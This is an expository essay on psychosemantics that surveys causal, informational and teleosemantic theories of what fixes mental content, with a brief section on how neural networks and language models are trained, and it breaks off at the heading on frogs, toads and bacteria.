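# Psychosemantics: what fixes the content of internal states, and how far it can be read from neural activity

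## What a theory of mental content has to explain

Psychosemantics is the part of the philosophy of mind that studies what mental states are about and, above all, what makes them about those things. Philosophers call this aboutness *intentionality*, which has no special connection to intending to do something. Dennett and Haugeland point out in *Intentionality* that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. The puzzle is how a brain can have states that are about things when it is a physical object, as an iceberg is.

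A theory of mental content has to explain why an internal state is about one thing rather than another, or about anything at all. Suppose some cells in a mouse's brain fire whenever a cat is near, and the mouse then freezes. The firing seems to represent the cat, but it also correlates with the smell of a cat, a certain outline against the light, danger, and activity in the nerves that run to those cells from the nose and eyes. The same problem arises for a unit in an artificial neural network that becomes active when the network receives a photograph of a cat.

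### Vehicles, contents and attitudes

The firing pattern is a *vehicle*, the physical or computational state that does the representing. Its *content* is what it represents. The two have different properties, since a firing pattern can represent something furry without being furry. Very different vehicles can also share a content. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, gives the example of John's belief that the sun is bright, his hope that it is, and the English and French sentences that mean it is. Philosophers usually call a content that can be true or false a *proposition*.

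The content of a whole thought includes at least its *truth condition*. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, defines this as the state of affairs that would make the thought or sentence true if it obtained. The truth condition of "Tom is Armenian" is Tom's being Armenian, even if Tom is Swiss. A false thought has just as definite a truth condition as a true one, and much of the subject's difficulty comes from this.

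Belief, desire, hope and fear are *propositional attitudes*, stances that a thinker takes towards a proposition. The stance matters as much as the proposition. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that an AI system that believes a war has broken out is in a very different state from one that has a war as its goal. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, divides the question of what makes an internal state the belief that grass is green into two questions, what makes it a belief and what gives it the content that grass is green. Theories of content mostly address the second question and leave the first to be settled separately.

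### Status, target and content

A person glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and mistakes it for a cat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) uses this case to separate three questions. The first is what makes the person's internal state a representation. The second is what makes the paper its *target*, the thing it has the function of representing on this occasion. The third is what gives it the content *cat*. The person misrepresents the paper because the content does not match the target. The entry's 2022 revision covers only the first and third questions, and most of the literature has concentrated on the third.

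Researchers in different fields use very different standards for what counts as a representation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a permissive usage, common in machine learning, in which any internal state that depends statistically on something represents it. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents their level of anxiety. Stricter usages require that the information be useful to the system and in a format the system could exploit, or that it actually affect what the system does. Two scientists can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a brain area "represents" cats.

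A separate distinction is between semantic and metasemantic theories. A *semantic* theory assigns contents, for example that the German word "Hund" applies to dogs. A *metasemantic* theory says what makes that assignment correct, which for "Hund" must have something to do with how German speakers use the word. Psychosemantics covers both tasks for mental states, but nearly all its controversies are metasemantic. The name comes from Jerry Fodor's 1987 book *Psychosemantics*. Ryder takes from it the phrase "psychosemantic theory", meaning a theory that does for mental representations what a semantic theory does for a language. Fodor's *Psychosemantics, or, where do truth conditions come from?* (1990) states the metasemantic question in its title.

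### Original and derived meaning

A thermometer seems to be about something too. In Ryder's example, an alcohol column 3.5 centimetres high carries the information that the air is at 10°C, but the reading may be wrong if the glass has a small hole. We could explain what the column means by appealing to the people who read it. But if their mental states also needed a reader, and that reader's states another, the explanation would never end. Many philosophers conclude that some states have *original* meaning, which does not depend on any other meaning, and that thermometers, maps and encyclopaedias have *derived* meaning, which comes from their makers and users. Speaks reports wide though not universal agreement that even the meaning of words derives from speakers' thoughts.

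*Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) rejects the doctrine of original meaning, using the example of a soft-drink machine. The machine contains a device, built in the United States, that enters a certain state when it receives a quarter. A metal slug sometimes puts it into the same state, and people call this an error only because the builders and owners want quarters. Such machines cannot tell US quarters from Panamanian quarter-balboa coins struck by American mints between 1966 and 1984. If the device is shipped to Panama, nothing inside it changes, but US quarters now count as slugs. When a quarter-balboa puts the device into that state on its first day there, the device could be correctly detecting a quarter-balboa or mistakenly detecting a US quarter. Dennett answers that this depends on whether somebody chose the device for its new job, and that if nobody did, there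 is no deeper fact to find.

Dennett expects his opponents to accept all this for a machine, but they disagree when he extends it to people. As he presents them, Fodor, John Searle and Fred Dretske hold that when Jones looks out of the window and thinks he sees a horse, there is a fact about what Jones thinks, regardless of how anyone interprets him. Dennett holds that Jones is a much more sophisticated version of the coin device.

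The regress argument shows that not all meaning can come from an earlier interpreter's meaning, but it does not decide between these views. It leaves open whether meaning that has no such source comes from something as ordinary as selection for a function, and whether it is as determinate as Jones's thought seems to Jones.

### Brentano's problem

Franz Brentano brought intentionality into modern philosophy in 1874 with the thesis that every mental phenomenon "includes something as object within itself" and that nothing merely physical does. Most later philosophers have met the thesis in the form Roderick Chisholm gave it in *Perceiving* (1957). Diogenes can sit in his tub only if there is a tub, but he can look for an honest man even if there are none. A physical relation can hold only between things that exist, whereas a thought can be about something that doesn't. According to this argument,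 then, a thought cannot be about something by standing in a physical relation to it.

Chisholm preferred to make the point about sentences. He called a simple sentence intentional if it uses a name or description in such a way that neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the thing exists, or that it does not. Similarly, "James believes there are tigers in India" can be true or false whether or not there are any. Replacing one name or description of a man with another can also make a true sentence about knowledge false. In 1944 most people knew that Eisenhower was in command, but nobody knew that the man who would succeed Truman was in command, though Eisenhower was that man. Chisholm claimed that we can describe everything non-psychological without such sentences, but that describing the mind requires either them or a special vocabulary that physics does not need.

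The problem is less Brentano's own than its name suggests. In *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, Crane argues that in 1874 Brentano took the objects of all thoughts, including thoughts about Paris, to be appearances within the mind. He was not worried about physicalism or about non-existent objects such as unicorns. The puzzle about non-existent objects arises only for someone who believes that Paris exists independently of thought, as Crane and nearly all his contemporaries do.

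Swapping names works badly as a test on sentences. Speaks observes that "the thick blue line on my map represents the St. Joseph River" ascribes aboutness yet seems to stay true under any other name for the river, while some purely biological sentences containing "because" fail the swapping test. The point about missing objects is harder to answer. One reply is that the idea of a unicorn is built from ideas of horses and horns, which do exist. But the same problem arises for the simple ideas, some of which may also refer to nothing, and the reply is hard to reconcile with the fact that people can think about a thing while being ignorant or mistaken about most of its features.

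A better reply is to accept the premises but point out that they exclude only theories on which each thought must stand in a physical relation to its own object. A thought could still get its content from physical facts about other occasions, or about what the state is for. A damaged pineal gland, for example, can have the function of secreting melatonin without secreting any. Biological things can therefore be directed at results that never come about. The open question is whether thought can be built up from this kind of directedness.

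### The tests a theory must pass

Fodor states the naturalist's demand as a formula: "R represents S" is true if and only if condition C holds, where C contains no word such as "means", "refers" or "believes". A theory that explains the content of the mouse's state by what the mouse *takes* the state to signify therefore explains nothing. The demand rests on a conviction Fodor expressed in 1987, that physicists will one day finish their list of the basic properties of things and aboutness will not be on it, so if aboutness is real, it must really be something else. Boghossian replies in *Naturalizing Content* that this begs the question by assuming that a property is real only if physical facts fix it. But he accepts that anyone who believes physical facts fix the facts about content must explain how they could, since a configuration of molecules and a belief about Purcell seem so different.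 A theory free of semantic words would supply that explanation.

A theory of content must also allow for error. Chisholm showed why this is difficult in a criticism of the logician Rudolf Carnap, who had proposed, roughly, that a word means whatever condition a thing must meet for the speaker to be willing to apply the word to it. Suppose Karl, who speaks German, sees a fox, takes it for a dog and says "Hund". By Carnap's definition the fox meets the condition for "Hund", so Karl has made no mistake. It doesn't help to use the condition that things meet *more often than not* when Karl applies the word. If Karl believes in unicorns and the only thing he ever takes for one is a horse, then horses satisfy his word for unicorns. The obvious repair is to refer to what Karl *believes* the thing to be, but that puts a semantic word back into condition C. It is therefore hard to allow for error without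 presupposing meaning.

Fodor found the same difficulty in causal accounts of thought, where it is known as the disjunction problem. A state of affairs must obtain to cause a thought, so if a thought's truth condition is simply whatever causes it, no thought can be false.

A theory should also assign reasonably determinate content. Ryder notes that whatever carries the information that a tuba is present also carries the information that a brass instrument is present, yet a person can recognise a tuba without knowing what brass instruments are. Similarly, a petrol gauge responds both to the level in the tank and to the current in its own wire. Baker and colleagues give the example of a cell in the primary visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one, which could represent an edge in the image, the boundary of an object or a scrap of texture. Ryder's standard for how much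 determinacy is enough is that a theory should not make people radically wrong about what they and others think, at least without a convincing explanation of the mistake. This standard constrains theories of human thought much more than theories of mouse thought, because nobody has a firm prior opinion about whether a mouse thinks *cat* or *dangerous thing over there*.

A theory of mental content has to explain how people can think about things that are absent or do not exist, as when they remember the dead, plan dinners or imagine unicorns. Speaks suggests that the name "Zeus" has a content but refers to nothing, and that a theory should therefore explain content first, with reference following from it when there is something to refer to. It is not obvious that states which merely track the surroundings can represent absent or nonexistent things.

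Lastly, a theory of content has to show how content helps explain behavior. People say that Anna went to the kitchen *because* she believed there was bread there, and the content of her belief explains where she went. But nerve cells act on one another through their electrical and chemical properties, and it is not clear what content adds to that explanation. The problem is hardest for *wide* content, which depends on a creature's surroundings or history. If content is wide, two animals that are physically identical at a given moment could think different things and yet move in exactly the same way when placed in the same spot. *Narrow* content, which depends only on what is inside the animal, avoids this added difficulty but weakens the link between thoughts and the world that makes them true.

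### Artificial networks

Several of the disputes now concern artificial neural networks, which consist of simple units arranged in *layers*. In the basic design, each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by *weights*, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to the units of the next layer. The weights store what the network has learned, and in ordinary use they stay the same from one input to the next. The *activations*, the numbers that the units produce, change with every input, and a list of them at one layer is an activation vector. On Chalmers's account, a network would hold standing beliefs, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, in its weights, and its current judgements in its activations.

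A language model is a network that takes in text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. It is trained mainly by *next-word prediction* on enormous quantities of text. At each position, the training program computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The program then works out how a small change in each of the model's weights would alter the penalty, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

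Developers then *fine-tune* the model. In the standard form of fine-tuning on human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which one they prefer, and further training adjusts the model's weights so that it produces answers the second network scores highly. Many developers also reward the model for solving problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or programming.

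None of these steps requires anyone to decide what a particular activation should stand for. The makers of a language model choose a loss function and training text, and training then shapes the internal states, whereas the makers of a thermometer choose its scale directly. It is therefore much less obvious for an activation vector than for a thermometer that any meaning it has must derive from its makers.

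### Six families of answers

According to causal and informational theories, the mouse's neural firing is about cats because cats cause it in the right conditions. Teleosemantic theories explain content by history, usually by the job for which natural selection or learning retained states of that type. Structural theories explain it by a match between the relations among the mouse's internal states and the relations among things in its world. Functional role theories explain it by what the state leads the animal to infer and do. Interpretationists hold that the mouse has a thought about cats if the best overall way of making sense of its behaviour credits it with one. Other philosophers doubt that any of these fixes content. Some treat talk of content as a convenient gloss on the science, some deny that simple systems have any content, and others trace content to conscious experience.

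## Causal and informational theories

A causal theory of content holds that a thought is about cats because cats cause it in some special way, which the theory must specify. Dennis Stampe brought the idea into the recent debate in 1977 with the example of a photograph of one of two identical twins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that the photograph resembles both twins, Judy and Trudy, equally, but is a photograph of Judy because of her part in producing it. Fodor prefers causation to resemblance for a further reason. A portrait and its sitter resemble each other, but the sitter does not represent the portrait.

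### The crude causal theory

Fodor called the simplest version the *crude causal theory* and set it out in order to improve on it. As Cummins (1989) formulates it in *Covariance II*, each occurrence of a mental symbol refers to its cause, and symbols of that type stand for the property whose instances reliably cause them. Any repeatable internal state, including a firing pattern, can be a symbol in this sense.

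Suppose that a mouse meets a cat 100 times, a dog in fog 100 times and something else 800 times. A group of cells in its brain fires at 90 of the cats, 10 of the foggy dogs and nothing else. The ten firings at dogs look like mistakes, but they are mistakes only if the firing means *cat*. According to the crude theory, the firing means whatever causes it, so it means *cat or foggy dog* and all 100 firings are correct. Given a firing, the probability of a cat is 0.9, while the probability of a cat or a foggy dog is 1. The disjunction problem is that the same reasoning turns any apparent mistake into a truth by adding its cause to the content.

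One might reply that dogs in fog don't *reliably* cause the firing, since 90 of the 100 had no effect. Cummins answers that we can always make the link reliable by describing the circumstances in more detail, because a dog in the same fog and at the same angle would make the cells fire again. Some mistakes are also systematic. If someone takes every shrew for a mouse, shrews reliably cause that person to think of mice.

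The ten cats that the mouse missed raise a different problem. If only some cats cause the firing, it could mean *cat of the kind that gets noticed*. A causal theorist can rule this out by requiring that every cat would cause the firing, given a fair chance. But whether a cat has a fair chance depends on what the mouse is attending to and what it already knows, and a theory of content cannot presuppose attention and knowledge.

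Stampe's remedy was to count only causes that operate under normal conditions. Twelve rings in a stump mean that the tree lived twelve years if the weather was normal, since a very bad year may leave no ring. Likewise, the neural firing in the mouse would mean whatever causes it in clear air, which excludes dogs seen in fog. Fodor objected that the firing might then mean *cat in clear air*. Even if it means *cat* in clear air, the theorist must explain why it keeps that meaning in fog, where *cat or dog* fits its causes better. The theorist must also specify which conditions are normal without defining them as those in which the animal gets things right.

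### Dretske's theory of information

Fred Dretske replaced bare causation with information, a notion he adapted from the mathematical theory of communication. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restates the definition from his 1981 book. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if

P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1 and P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1,

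where *k* is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol left only if its reading makes this certain. The link must also be lawful. The thermometer in one room carries no information about the room next door, even if both happen to be at the same temperature.

Dretske had three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could make *F* and *G* each 0.91 probable but *F and G* less than 0.9 probable, so it would carry two pieces of information without carrying their combination. A message could also get lost in a chain of signals even though every link passed it on, because the small uncertainties at each link add up. Lastly, information would lose its connection with knowledge, because nobody can know that a ball is red merely from the fact that it came from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white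 ones.

Dretske's definition demands certainty, which almost nothing in nature provides. To avoid concluding that no signal carries information, he measures information against a background that we hold fixed, which he calls the *channel conditions*. The spring in a voltmeter could go slack, but engineers disregard this when they work out what the pointer indicates, just as we disregard dust when we call a room empty. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thinks this idealises too much. Particle counters always miss some particles and register some that are not there, yet physicists learn a great deal from them. He accepts that information decays as it passes along a chain, as it does in real copying. Suppes's view describes scientific practice more accurately, and most later informational theories have dropped the demand for certainty.

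Under Dretske's definition, the mouse's firing carries the information that there is a cat or a foggy dog, but not that there is a cat. Making clear air a channel condition raises the probability of a cat to 1, but only by excluding the cases in which the mouse goes wrong. On this account information is always true, so the content of beliefs, which can be false, cannot simply be the information they carry.

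Dretske uses learning to explain how a belief can be false. Blue ink on a map means water because mapmakers use it to carry that information, and it still means water even where a mapmaker has mistakenly printed it over dry land. Nobody assigns such a role to neurons, but a teacher can show a child birds and other things, and correct the child's answers, until some structure in the child's brain responds to the information that a thing is a bird. The structure then keeps that content. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the structure is active without carrying the information it developed to carry, and the child has a false belief.

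Learning also makes the content more specific. Anything that carries the information that a sample is water also carries the information that it contains oxygen atoms. But a child who has learned to recognise water will not respond in the same way to rust or air, which also contain oxygen, so the child has learned to pick up signs of water rather than oxygen.

The disjunction problem arises during the learning period too. Suppose the mouse learned about cats entirely in clear air. No foggy dog came by, but the cells would have fired if one had. Lawful links cover what would happen as well as what did, so even during training the firing carried only the information that there was a cat or a foggy dog. A defender could reply that the trainer kept the fog away because the lesson was meant to be about cats, but then the trainer's intention fixes the content, and the theory was supposed to do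 without intentions. Fodor made both points and added that there is no principled moment at which learning stops. Cummins notes that animals seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it, and that the account does not cover innate representations. Dretske later relied instead on what a state has the function of indicating, an idea that belongs to teleosemantics.

### Comparing probabilities

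In later informational theories, a state's content is the candidate with the strongest statistical link to it. The table gives the figures for the mouse. The last column shows how much a firing raises the probability of each candidate, calculated as log₂[P(firing | candidate) / P(firing)], where P(firing) is 0.1.

| Candidate content | P(candidate given firing) | P(firing given candidate) | Bits |
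|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.17 |
| Foggy dog | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Cat or foggy dog | 1 | 0.5 | 2.32 |

*Cat or foggy dog* does best on certainty, but *cat* does better on the other two measures. The firing carries no information about foggy dogs alone, since the probability of a foggy dog is 0.1 with or without the firing.

Marius Usher based the theory in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001) on such comparisons. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, state it as two conditions. A state *R* represents *S* if and only if *S* makes *R* more probable than any other candidate does, and *R* makes *S* more probable than any other state does. The second condition matters when an animal has several states. If the mouse also has a state that responds to mammals in general, cats may trigger that state very reliably, but it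 is weaker evidence of a cat than activity in the cat cells is.

In Chris Eliasmith's similar theory, a neural state represents the set of causally related events with which it has the highest statistical dependence under all stimulus conditions. He considers how well a stimulus predicts the response, as an experimenter would, but also how well the response predicts the stimulus, because the animal has to infer the stimulus from the response. The causal requirement stops one mental state from representing another merely because both have the same cause.

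Robert Rupert's *best-test theory* uses only the probability of the state given the stimulus, measured over the creature's actual life. He considers only *natural kinds*, groups such as gold or dogs that exist in nature whether or not anyone classifies them.

All of these theories allow for error, even frequent error. If cats became rare and the mouse met only 10, the cells would fire at about 9 cats and 10 foggy dogs, so most firings would be wrong. But a cat would still set the cells off nine times in ten and a foggy dog only one time in ten, so by that measure the content would still be *cat*. The theories also resemble how neuroscientists assign content. Artiga and Sebastián point out that since Hubel and Wiesel's work in 1959, many researchers have taken a cell in early vision to represent whatever stimulus excites it most.

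The same measure favours categories that are too narrow. Suppose that the ten cats the mouse missed were all in the dark. The probability of a firing given a cat *in the light* is then 1, higher than the 0.9 for cats, so the firing should mean *cat in the light*. Rupert can exclude this candidate because cats in the light are not a natural kind, but the restriction to natural kinds also means that his theory does not apply to thoughts about chairs or birthdays.

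Artiga and Sebastián raise a different objection, based on mimicry. The dronefly is a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee, and predators avoid both. Suppose that a bee and a dronefly each have a 0.6 probability of triggering a predator's avoidance state, and that 40% of the insects the predator meets are bees and 60% are droneflies. Droneflies then cause 60% of the firings. Since the two insects are equally good at causing the state, neither satisfies Usher's first condition. If bees then evolved to look a little less like typical bees, droneflies would become the best cause, and the state would represent droneflies. Artiga and Sebastián argue that this would leave the predator's behaviour unexplained, because a state that meant *dronefly* would give it no reason to refuse a harmless meal. Rupert seems willing to accept the corresponding result in a similar case about mates. The objection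 is strong, but it depends on what the state leads the animal to do, which purely informational theories leave out.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own theory keeps all the causes but treats one as more basic than the others. In the version in his 1987 book *Psychosemantics*, the mouse's firing means *cat* because the first of these statements is true and the second is false:

- If cats did not cause the firing, foggy dogs would not cause it either.
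- If foggy dogs did not cause the firing, cats would not cause it either.

Dogs in fog make the cells fire only because they look like cats, but a mouse that learned to recognise dogs in fog would still respond to cats. The link from dogs to the firing depends on the link from cats, and not the other way round. Fodor calls this *asymmetric dependence*. If the firing meant *cat or dog in fog*, neither link would depend on the other.

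In *A Theory of Content* (1990), Fodor restated the theory in terms of laws. For the mouse's firing to mean *cat*, it is enough that:

1. It is a law that cats cause the firing.
2. Cats have actually caused some firings.
3. Anything else that actually causes the firing does so only because cats do, and the reverse is not true.

The laws are ordinary ones, like those of geology, which hold when all else is equal. Fodor also considered dropping condition 2, because it would exclude thoughts about things that have never existed.

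The dependence must also hold at a single time. Pavlov's dogs salivated at a bell only because food had earlier made them salivate, but saliva does not mean *food*. Once the training is over, the bell would still cause salivation even if food no longer did, so the required kind of dependence is absent.

Cummins doubts that the mouse meets the conditions. Cats cause a catlike appearance, which causes the firing, and dogs seen in fog produce the same appearance. If the appearance stopped causing the firing, neither cats nor dogs would set off the cells. If instead something disfigured all cats, cats would no longer set off the cells, but dogs seen in fog still would. Fodor needs the dogs' effect on the cells to depend on the cats' effect, but not the reverse. To get this asymmetry, he must suppose that cats stop causing the firing because the appearance no longer causes it, but that dogs stop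 causing it because their looks change. Cummins admits that Fodor could stipulate this, but thinks that the theory would then no longer explain anything.

*Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* turns this into a general objection. The mechanism linking cats to the firing includes a step from cats to their appearance, which plays no role in the other links. Removing that step would therefore destroy the supposedly basic law and leave the others in place. Fodor thought it was enough to consider hypothetical cases in which his conditions hold, since he was offering only a sufficient condition for content. The article replies that we have to ask whether the actual laws have the required structure. That seems right if the aim is to explain the thoughts people actually have, because a hypothetical case could show only that some physical system might have content.

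The theory also has difficulty with things that people cannot tell apart. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals that people once took for a single stone, jade. When nobody could distinguish them, anything that stopped one from causing thoughts of jade would have stopped the other too. Each mineral's link to the thought depends on the other's, so neither mineral can be the content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, jade cannot be the content either, because its link would also break if either mineral's link did.

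### Thoughts that prompt other thoughts

Many thoughts about cats have causes other than cats. If someone asks which animal miaows, the listener thinks of a cat without making any mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* use a similar example to show that the disjunction problem extends beyond cases of error. A theory must also explain why the listener's thought does not mean *cat or question about miaowing*.

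Fodor's theory does well when a question makes a listener think of cats, since the question does so only because the listener has a thought that cats can cause. Rupert's theory does less well. A small child who has seldom seen a pig may think of one more reliably on hearing "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" than on seeing a pig, and Rupert's theory would then imply that the child's thought is about the question.

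Electrodes are more awkward for Fodor, because the right current would make the cells fire whether or not cats ever did. His third condition covers only things that *actually* cause the state, so electrodes pose no problem for the great majority of people, who never have one in their brains. But the condition fails for a surgical patient once the surgeon switches on the current, and the patient's thoughts about cats should not lose their content as a result.

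### Near and distant causes

A cat makes the mouse's cells fire by way of light, a pattern on the retina and activity in the optic nerve. A theory of content must explain why the firing is about the cat and not about one of these intermediate steps. Philosophers call the cat the *distal* cause and the retinal pattern a *proximal* one.

Comparing probabilities tends to favour the proximal cause. Suppose that a pattern falls on the mouse's retina in exactly the 100 encounters in which the cells fire. The probability of the firing given the pattern and the probability of the pattern given the firing are then both 1, whereas for cats both probabilities are only 0.9. This is typical, because each further step between cause and effect adds a chance of error. Rupert can again reply that a retinal pattern is not a natural kind. Dretske's definition instead includes too much. If a firing carries the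 information that the pattern is present, and the pattern carries the information that a cat or foggy dog is present, then the firing carries both pieces of information.

Fodor's conditions also imply that the firing means the retinal pattern, rather than cats, if cats cause the firing through only one pattern. If cats looked different, they would no longer cause the firing, but the pattern still would. If the pattern stopped causing the firing, however, cats would stop causing it too. The link from cats to the firing therefore depends on the link from the pattern to the firing, but not vice versa.

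Fodor replied in 1990 that people can recognise cats by countless sights, sounds and smells, and that the list is open-ended because new knowledge can turn almost anything into a sign of a cat. He argued that cats can figure in a law but an open-ended list cannot. This explains why a person's thoughts can be about things beyond the retina, though a simple detector with a single input would still represent only its own stimulation. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that with so many routes from cats to the thought, there may be no basic link on which the others depend. If one sight stopped causing the thought, cats could still cause it in other ways, and if cats came to look and sound completely different, the old sights and sounds would still cause the thought. If none of these links depends on the others in the way Fodor needs, his conditions give the thought no content.

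### Does the dependence presuppose meaning?

Critics also ask why dogs in fog should be able to cause the firing only because cats can. The firing is an electrochemical event, so one would expect many things to produce it independently. The natural explanation is that the firing means *cat* and the mouse mistakes the dog for a cat. But if the firing's meaning explains the dependence, it cannot also result from it.

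Putnam makes a similar point about words in *A Theory of Reference*. Asked what would happen if cats did not cause people to say "cat", we would want to know what situation the questioner had in mind. The obvious one is that "cat" means something else, but Fodor cannot appeal to that. Putnam also argues that what counts as the cause of an event depends on people's interests, and that having an interest in something already involves having thoughts about it. When a pressure cooker explodes, for example, we blame the stuck valve and ignore the lack of holes in the rest of the vessel, although both contributed.

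Fodor replies that his theory needs only the dependence to exist, and doesn't have to explain what produces it. In a 1987 passage that Cummins quotes, Fodor allows that people track protons through inferences that themselves have content. But he argues that "it's the existence of a reliable mind/world correlation that counts", and that he can state this in purely causal terms. This meets his own demand for a condition without semantic words. Cummins thinks the demand was too weak. Someone could define caloric, the fluid that people once thought made things hot, as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lighted stove. The definition does not mention caloric, but it doesn't explain what caloric is. Cummins concludes that if cats cause thoughts of cats only because the thinker already has other representations, the causal link cannot explain representation in general.

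This argument is most persuasive for protons, which people can detect only with instruments and a lot of theory. It is weaker for a simple sensory state, where the causal chain from object to state may involve no inference. Putnam's point about causes counts against causal explanation in geology as much as in psychology, as he recognises, so it gives no special reason to reject a causal theory of content.

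### Which contents the approach explains

Causal and informational theories work best for things that people and animals can perceive, such as red, loud noises, cats and water, because experimenters can vary the stimulus and measure how dependably the state follows. Fodor took red as a model, since there are known circumstances in which red things control when people think *red*. Even this case is disputed, because some philosophers hold that nothing is really coloured. If they are right, every thought that something is red is false, and there are no red things to be its basic cause.

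Thoughts about things that do not exist are harder for causal theories to explain. Fodor can say that a law links unicorns to thoughts of unicorns even though there are no unicorns, because laws connect properties. This does not help with Vulcan, the planet that astronomers once wrongly believed to orbit closer to the Sun than Mercury, because Vulcan would be an individual and not a property. Putnam argues that witches are harder still. The idea of magical powers may be incoherent, and if it is, there is no possible situation in which witches cause anything.

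Democracy has no characteristic look or sound. People come to think about it through speeches, newspapers and arguments, most of which could equally prompt thoughts about elections or government. Putnam invents the word "superbillionaire" for someone with at least a hundred billion dollars, and imagines a world in which the few such people hide their wealth and never use the word. The word would still refer to them, even though no superbillionaire had ever caused anyone to say it, because its definition fixes what it refers to. Much of our understanding of democracy seems to depend in the same way on how it connects with other ideas.

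Logical and mathematical ideas such as "not" and "plus" have no causes of this kind, because they stand for abstract operations, which nobody encounters. Causal theorists usually respond by claiming only that their conditions are sufficient for content, so other states may get their content differently. The usual proposal for "not" is that its meaning comes from its role in reasoning.

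## Teleosemantics

Causal theories have trouble explaining why the mouse is wrong when its cells fire at a dog in fog. Teleosemantic theories explain the mistake by appeal to biological function. A heart that has stopped beating still has the function of pumping blood, which is why something is wrong with it. Similarly, if the mouse's cells have a function that involves cats, they can fail to perform it when they fire at the dog, even though the dog caused the firing.

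### Selected functions

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed an analysis that explains the difference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, the function of X is Z if and only if:

1. Z is a consequence of X's being there.
2. X is there because it does Z.

Wright defines a thing's function as the effect that explains why the thing is there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because they make a sound, so pumping is the heart's function. Wright wanted the definition to cover tools as well, since a tool is there because somebody expected it to do something.

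The formula has two faults. A diseased heart that cannot pump fails the first condition, so pumping would not be its function and it could not be malfunctioning. The second condition is also too broad. If a man grips a live pole and the current stops him from letting go, his grip is there because it lets electricity run through him, but that is not its function. Wright later added that the consequence must be beneficial, which in biology means that it helps organisms survive and reproduce.

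Karen Neander's definition of 1991 drops the first condition and specifies the process behind the second. A part of an organism has the function of doing whatever earlier parts of that type did that:

- contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors, meaning their success in passing on their genes, including the copies that relatives carry; and
- caused natural selection to favour the genotype that produces such parts.

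On this definition, a particular heart has its function because of what *other* hearts did. It can therefore have the function of pumping without being able to pump, as malfunction requires. Robert Cummins offers a rival account, in which a part's function is its contribution to some activity of the whole system. If a part must be able to make that contribution, a failed heart no longer has the function of pumping. Some defenders of this approach reply that malfunctioning just means working in an unusual way. But Papineau (2016) points out in *Teleosemantics* that sperm are for fertilising eggs, even though nearly all of them die without doing so.

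Functions of this kind are descriptive. Saying that a heart is "supposed" to pump describes a history of selection and implies nothing about what anyone ought to do. A trait can also lose its function. A penguin's flippers descend from wings that selection favoured for flight, but they are not for flying. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore base functions only on recent selection, which includes the continual removal of harmful mutations.

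Bence Nanay suspects that this definition of function is circular, because we classify something as a heart partly by its function, and the definition then uses that classification to find the function. Neander and Alex Rosenberg answer that biologists can first trace a line of descent and then divide it where selection for pumping began or stopped. Neither step requires them to know the function in advance.

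Conditioning, like natural selection, retains things because of their effects. A brain state that happens to trigger a rewarding movement becomes more likely to trigger it again. The link between the state and the movement then persists because of what it does, but it forms within a single lifetime. Justin Garson adds neural selection, in which a developing brain keeps some of its connections and loses others. Nothing is copied in this process, so Garson needs a looser notion of selection that includes mere retention. It cannot include every kind of retention, since hard pebbles outlast soft ones on a beach and no pebble has the function of being hard. Philosophers have not agreed on which kinds should count. The question matters because people learn most of their concepts, and a theory that recognised only inherited functions would leave those concepts without content.

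### How a function makes room for error

Suppose the mouse has its cat cells because their firing made earlier mice freeze, and freezing saved them from cats. Dogs in fog also set the cells off, but these dogs were harmless, so freezing gained the mice nothing. A theory that bases content on what made the firing useful, rather than on everything that caused it, can therefore count the firings at dogs as mistakes, including those during selection. Dretske's early theory could not count such early firings as mistakes, because it required a perfect link during the learning period.

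The mistakes can outnumber the successes. Papineau uses the example of vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys that hear these calls run into trees, look up or look down, respectively. Suppose that looking up needlessly reduces fitness by one unit and missing an eagle reduces it by 1,000. Calling then improves fitness on average whenever the probability of an eagle is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so a well-adapted monkey might be wrong almost every time it calls. The call would still mean *eagle*, because looking up has helped monkeys only when an eagle was there.

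The monkey in this example calls at a passing cloud because selection made it cautious, and nothing inside it is damaged. Teleosemantics must therefore allow a state to fail in its function because of unsuitable surroundings as well as internal damage. Papineau accepts this, but Neander thinks it strange to say that a simple animal is in error when its sensory system is working exactly as it evolved to work.

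Critics such as Alvin Plantinga and Tyler Burge object that selection favours beliefs for their success rather than their truth. Many people overrate their own social standing, for example, and this false belief may help them by making them more enterprising. Papineau replies that such a belief has two functions, keeping up the person's confidence and guiding action towards whatever the person currently wants, and that only the second determines what the belief is about. Someone who overrates their status and enters a popularity contest to win $100 will probably not get the money. The reply seems right, but it depends on a reason, independent of truth, for treating the guidance of action as the function that fixes content.

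### Frogs, toads and bacteria

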